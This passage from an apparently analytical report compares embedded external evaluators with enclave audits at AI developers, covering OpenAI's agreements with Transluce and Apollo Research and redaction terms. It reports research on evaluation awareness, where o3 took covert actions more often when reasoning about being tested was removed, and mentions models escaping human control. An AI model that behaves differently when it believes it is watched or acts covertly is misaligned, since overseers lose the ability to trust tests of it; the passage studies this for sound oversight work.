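The November agreements give evaluators more control. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its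 work as an essential part of the agreement.

Two of the restrictions are still serious. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that one of them exceeded a probability threshold, the public wouldn't learn of it. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would still find out, because it receives the complete findings. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

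OpenAI had set out its general approach in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before publication and to be able to request redactions. OpenAI also wants assessors to test safeguards with "grey box access". That could include log-probabilities, but seeing how safety filters respond would more obviously help assessors test safeguards.

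Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. Developers would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. In a probability audit, a developer could reasonably remove the dangerous answer that the auditor scored, but readers would still need its probability, the sampling settings and the number of wordings tested.

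### The case for embedding, and doubts about it

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late, because a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and an auditor can't learn from logits whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alerts.

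Its other main argument concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the o3 model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is also a problem for threshold audits, because if a model recognises the auditor's prompts as a test, even an exact probability may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

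Log-probabilities can't solve this problem alone. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it in writing only 0.8% of the time. Apollo Research's minimum list for outside evaluators accordingly includes raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards. The list doesn't name logits, but it would cover them indirectly because it also asks for outsiders to get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used.

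Charnock, Williams and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, add that embedding auditors can be more secure than giving them remote access of the same depth, because the developer can control the room and what leaves it. They also think embedding makes unexpected findings easier to pursue, because an auditor who notices an odd result can ask the engineer responsible and look at the next system without negotiating a new interface.

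The paper acknowledges that developers have real reasons to hesitate about hosting evaluators on site. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or uncover misconduct that creates legal or reputational risks. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. Apollo Research also presents outside review as a way to protect secrets, because an evaluator can study sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, since they couldn't check the evidence.

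*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states a different objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

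This objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for a threshold audit. An auditor can check the claim that a model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt with a probability below 0.001, and log-probabilities are direct evidence for it. The objection is strong again when someone treats that narrow result as evidence that the model is safe in general.

### Embedding and enclaves compared

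Embedding and enclaves both keep the weights under the developer's control or in sealed hardware, but they suit different audits.

| | Embedded assessment | Enclave audit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Models, records, procedures and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything the approved code can compute from the model |
| Independence | The developer can choose the assessors and control their workplace | Attestation limits how far the auditor must trust the developer |
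| Auditors served | Few, because each team needs vetting, space and staff time | Potentially many, if they reuse approved code |
| Developer's secrets | Assessors may see or overhear more than the audit needs | Only approved results should leave |
| Auditor's secrets | The developer may be able to see prompts and methods | The developer shouldn't see the prompts |

Goyal, Cen and Ho note that embedding trades some independence for depth. Under the November terms, OpenAI reviews and approves Transluce's staff, supplies their devices and pays for the computing, although Transluce takes no fee. The Code of Practice requires external evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but it is unclear how much free computing and office space an auditor can accept before it becomes operationally dependent. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its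 main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, and because OpenAI considered buying the company, according to a report he cites.

An enclave reduces the need to trust either the company or the auditor, but only for questions that can be settled by running code. An auditor can't use it to find out whether the company ignored an earlier warning or loaded a safer model than the one in daily use. An embedded assessor might discover both by reading records and talking to staff.

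Embedding auditors at a developer puts their secrets at particular risk, because prompts typed into the developer's laptop have little technical protection. Auditors could reduce the damage from a leak by using new prompts each time, or by running the most sensitive ones in an enclave on the same premises.

A developer can host only a limited number of auditors. Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. A university group with one good test is unlikely to get such an invitation, but it could submit prompts to a scoring program that both sides had already approved. Apollo Research points out that a specialist evaluator can apply its expertise at several developers, which makes better use of scarce staff. But working with several developers also makes each one more concerned about what the evaluator will remember when it visits a competitor.

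Embedding assessors is further along in practice, since developers can arrange it with contracts and office space they already have. It doesn't have to wait for the secure infrastructure that the RUSI report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus discuss. If the developer agrees, an embedded assessor can compute log-probabilities on the company's own machines and take away only the totals.
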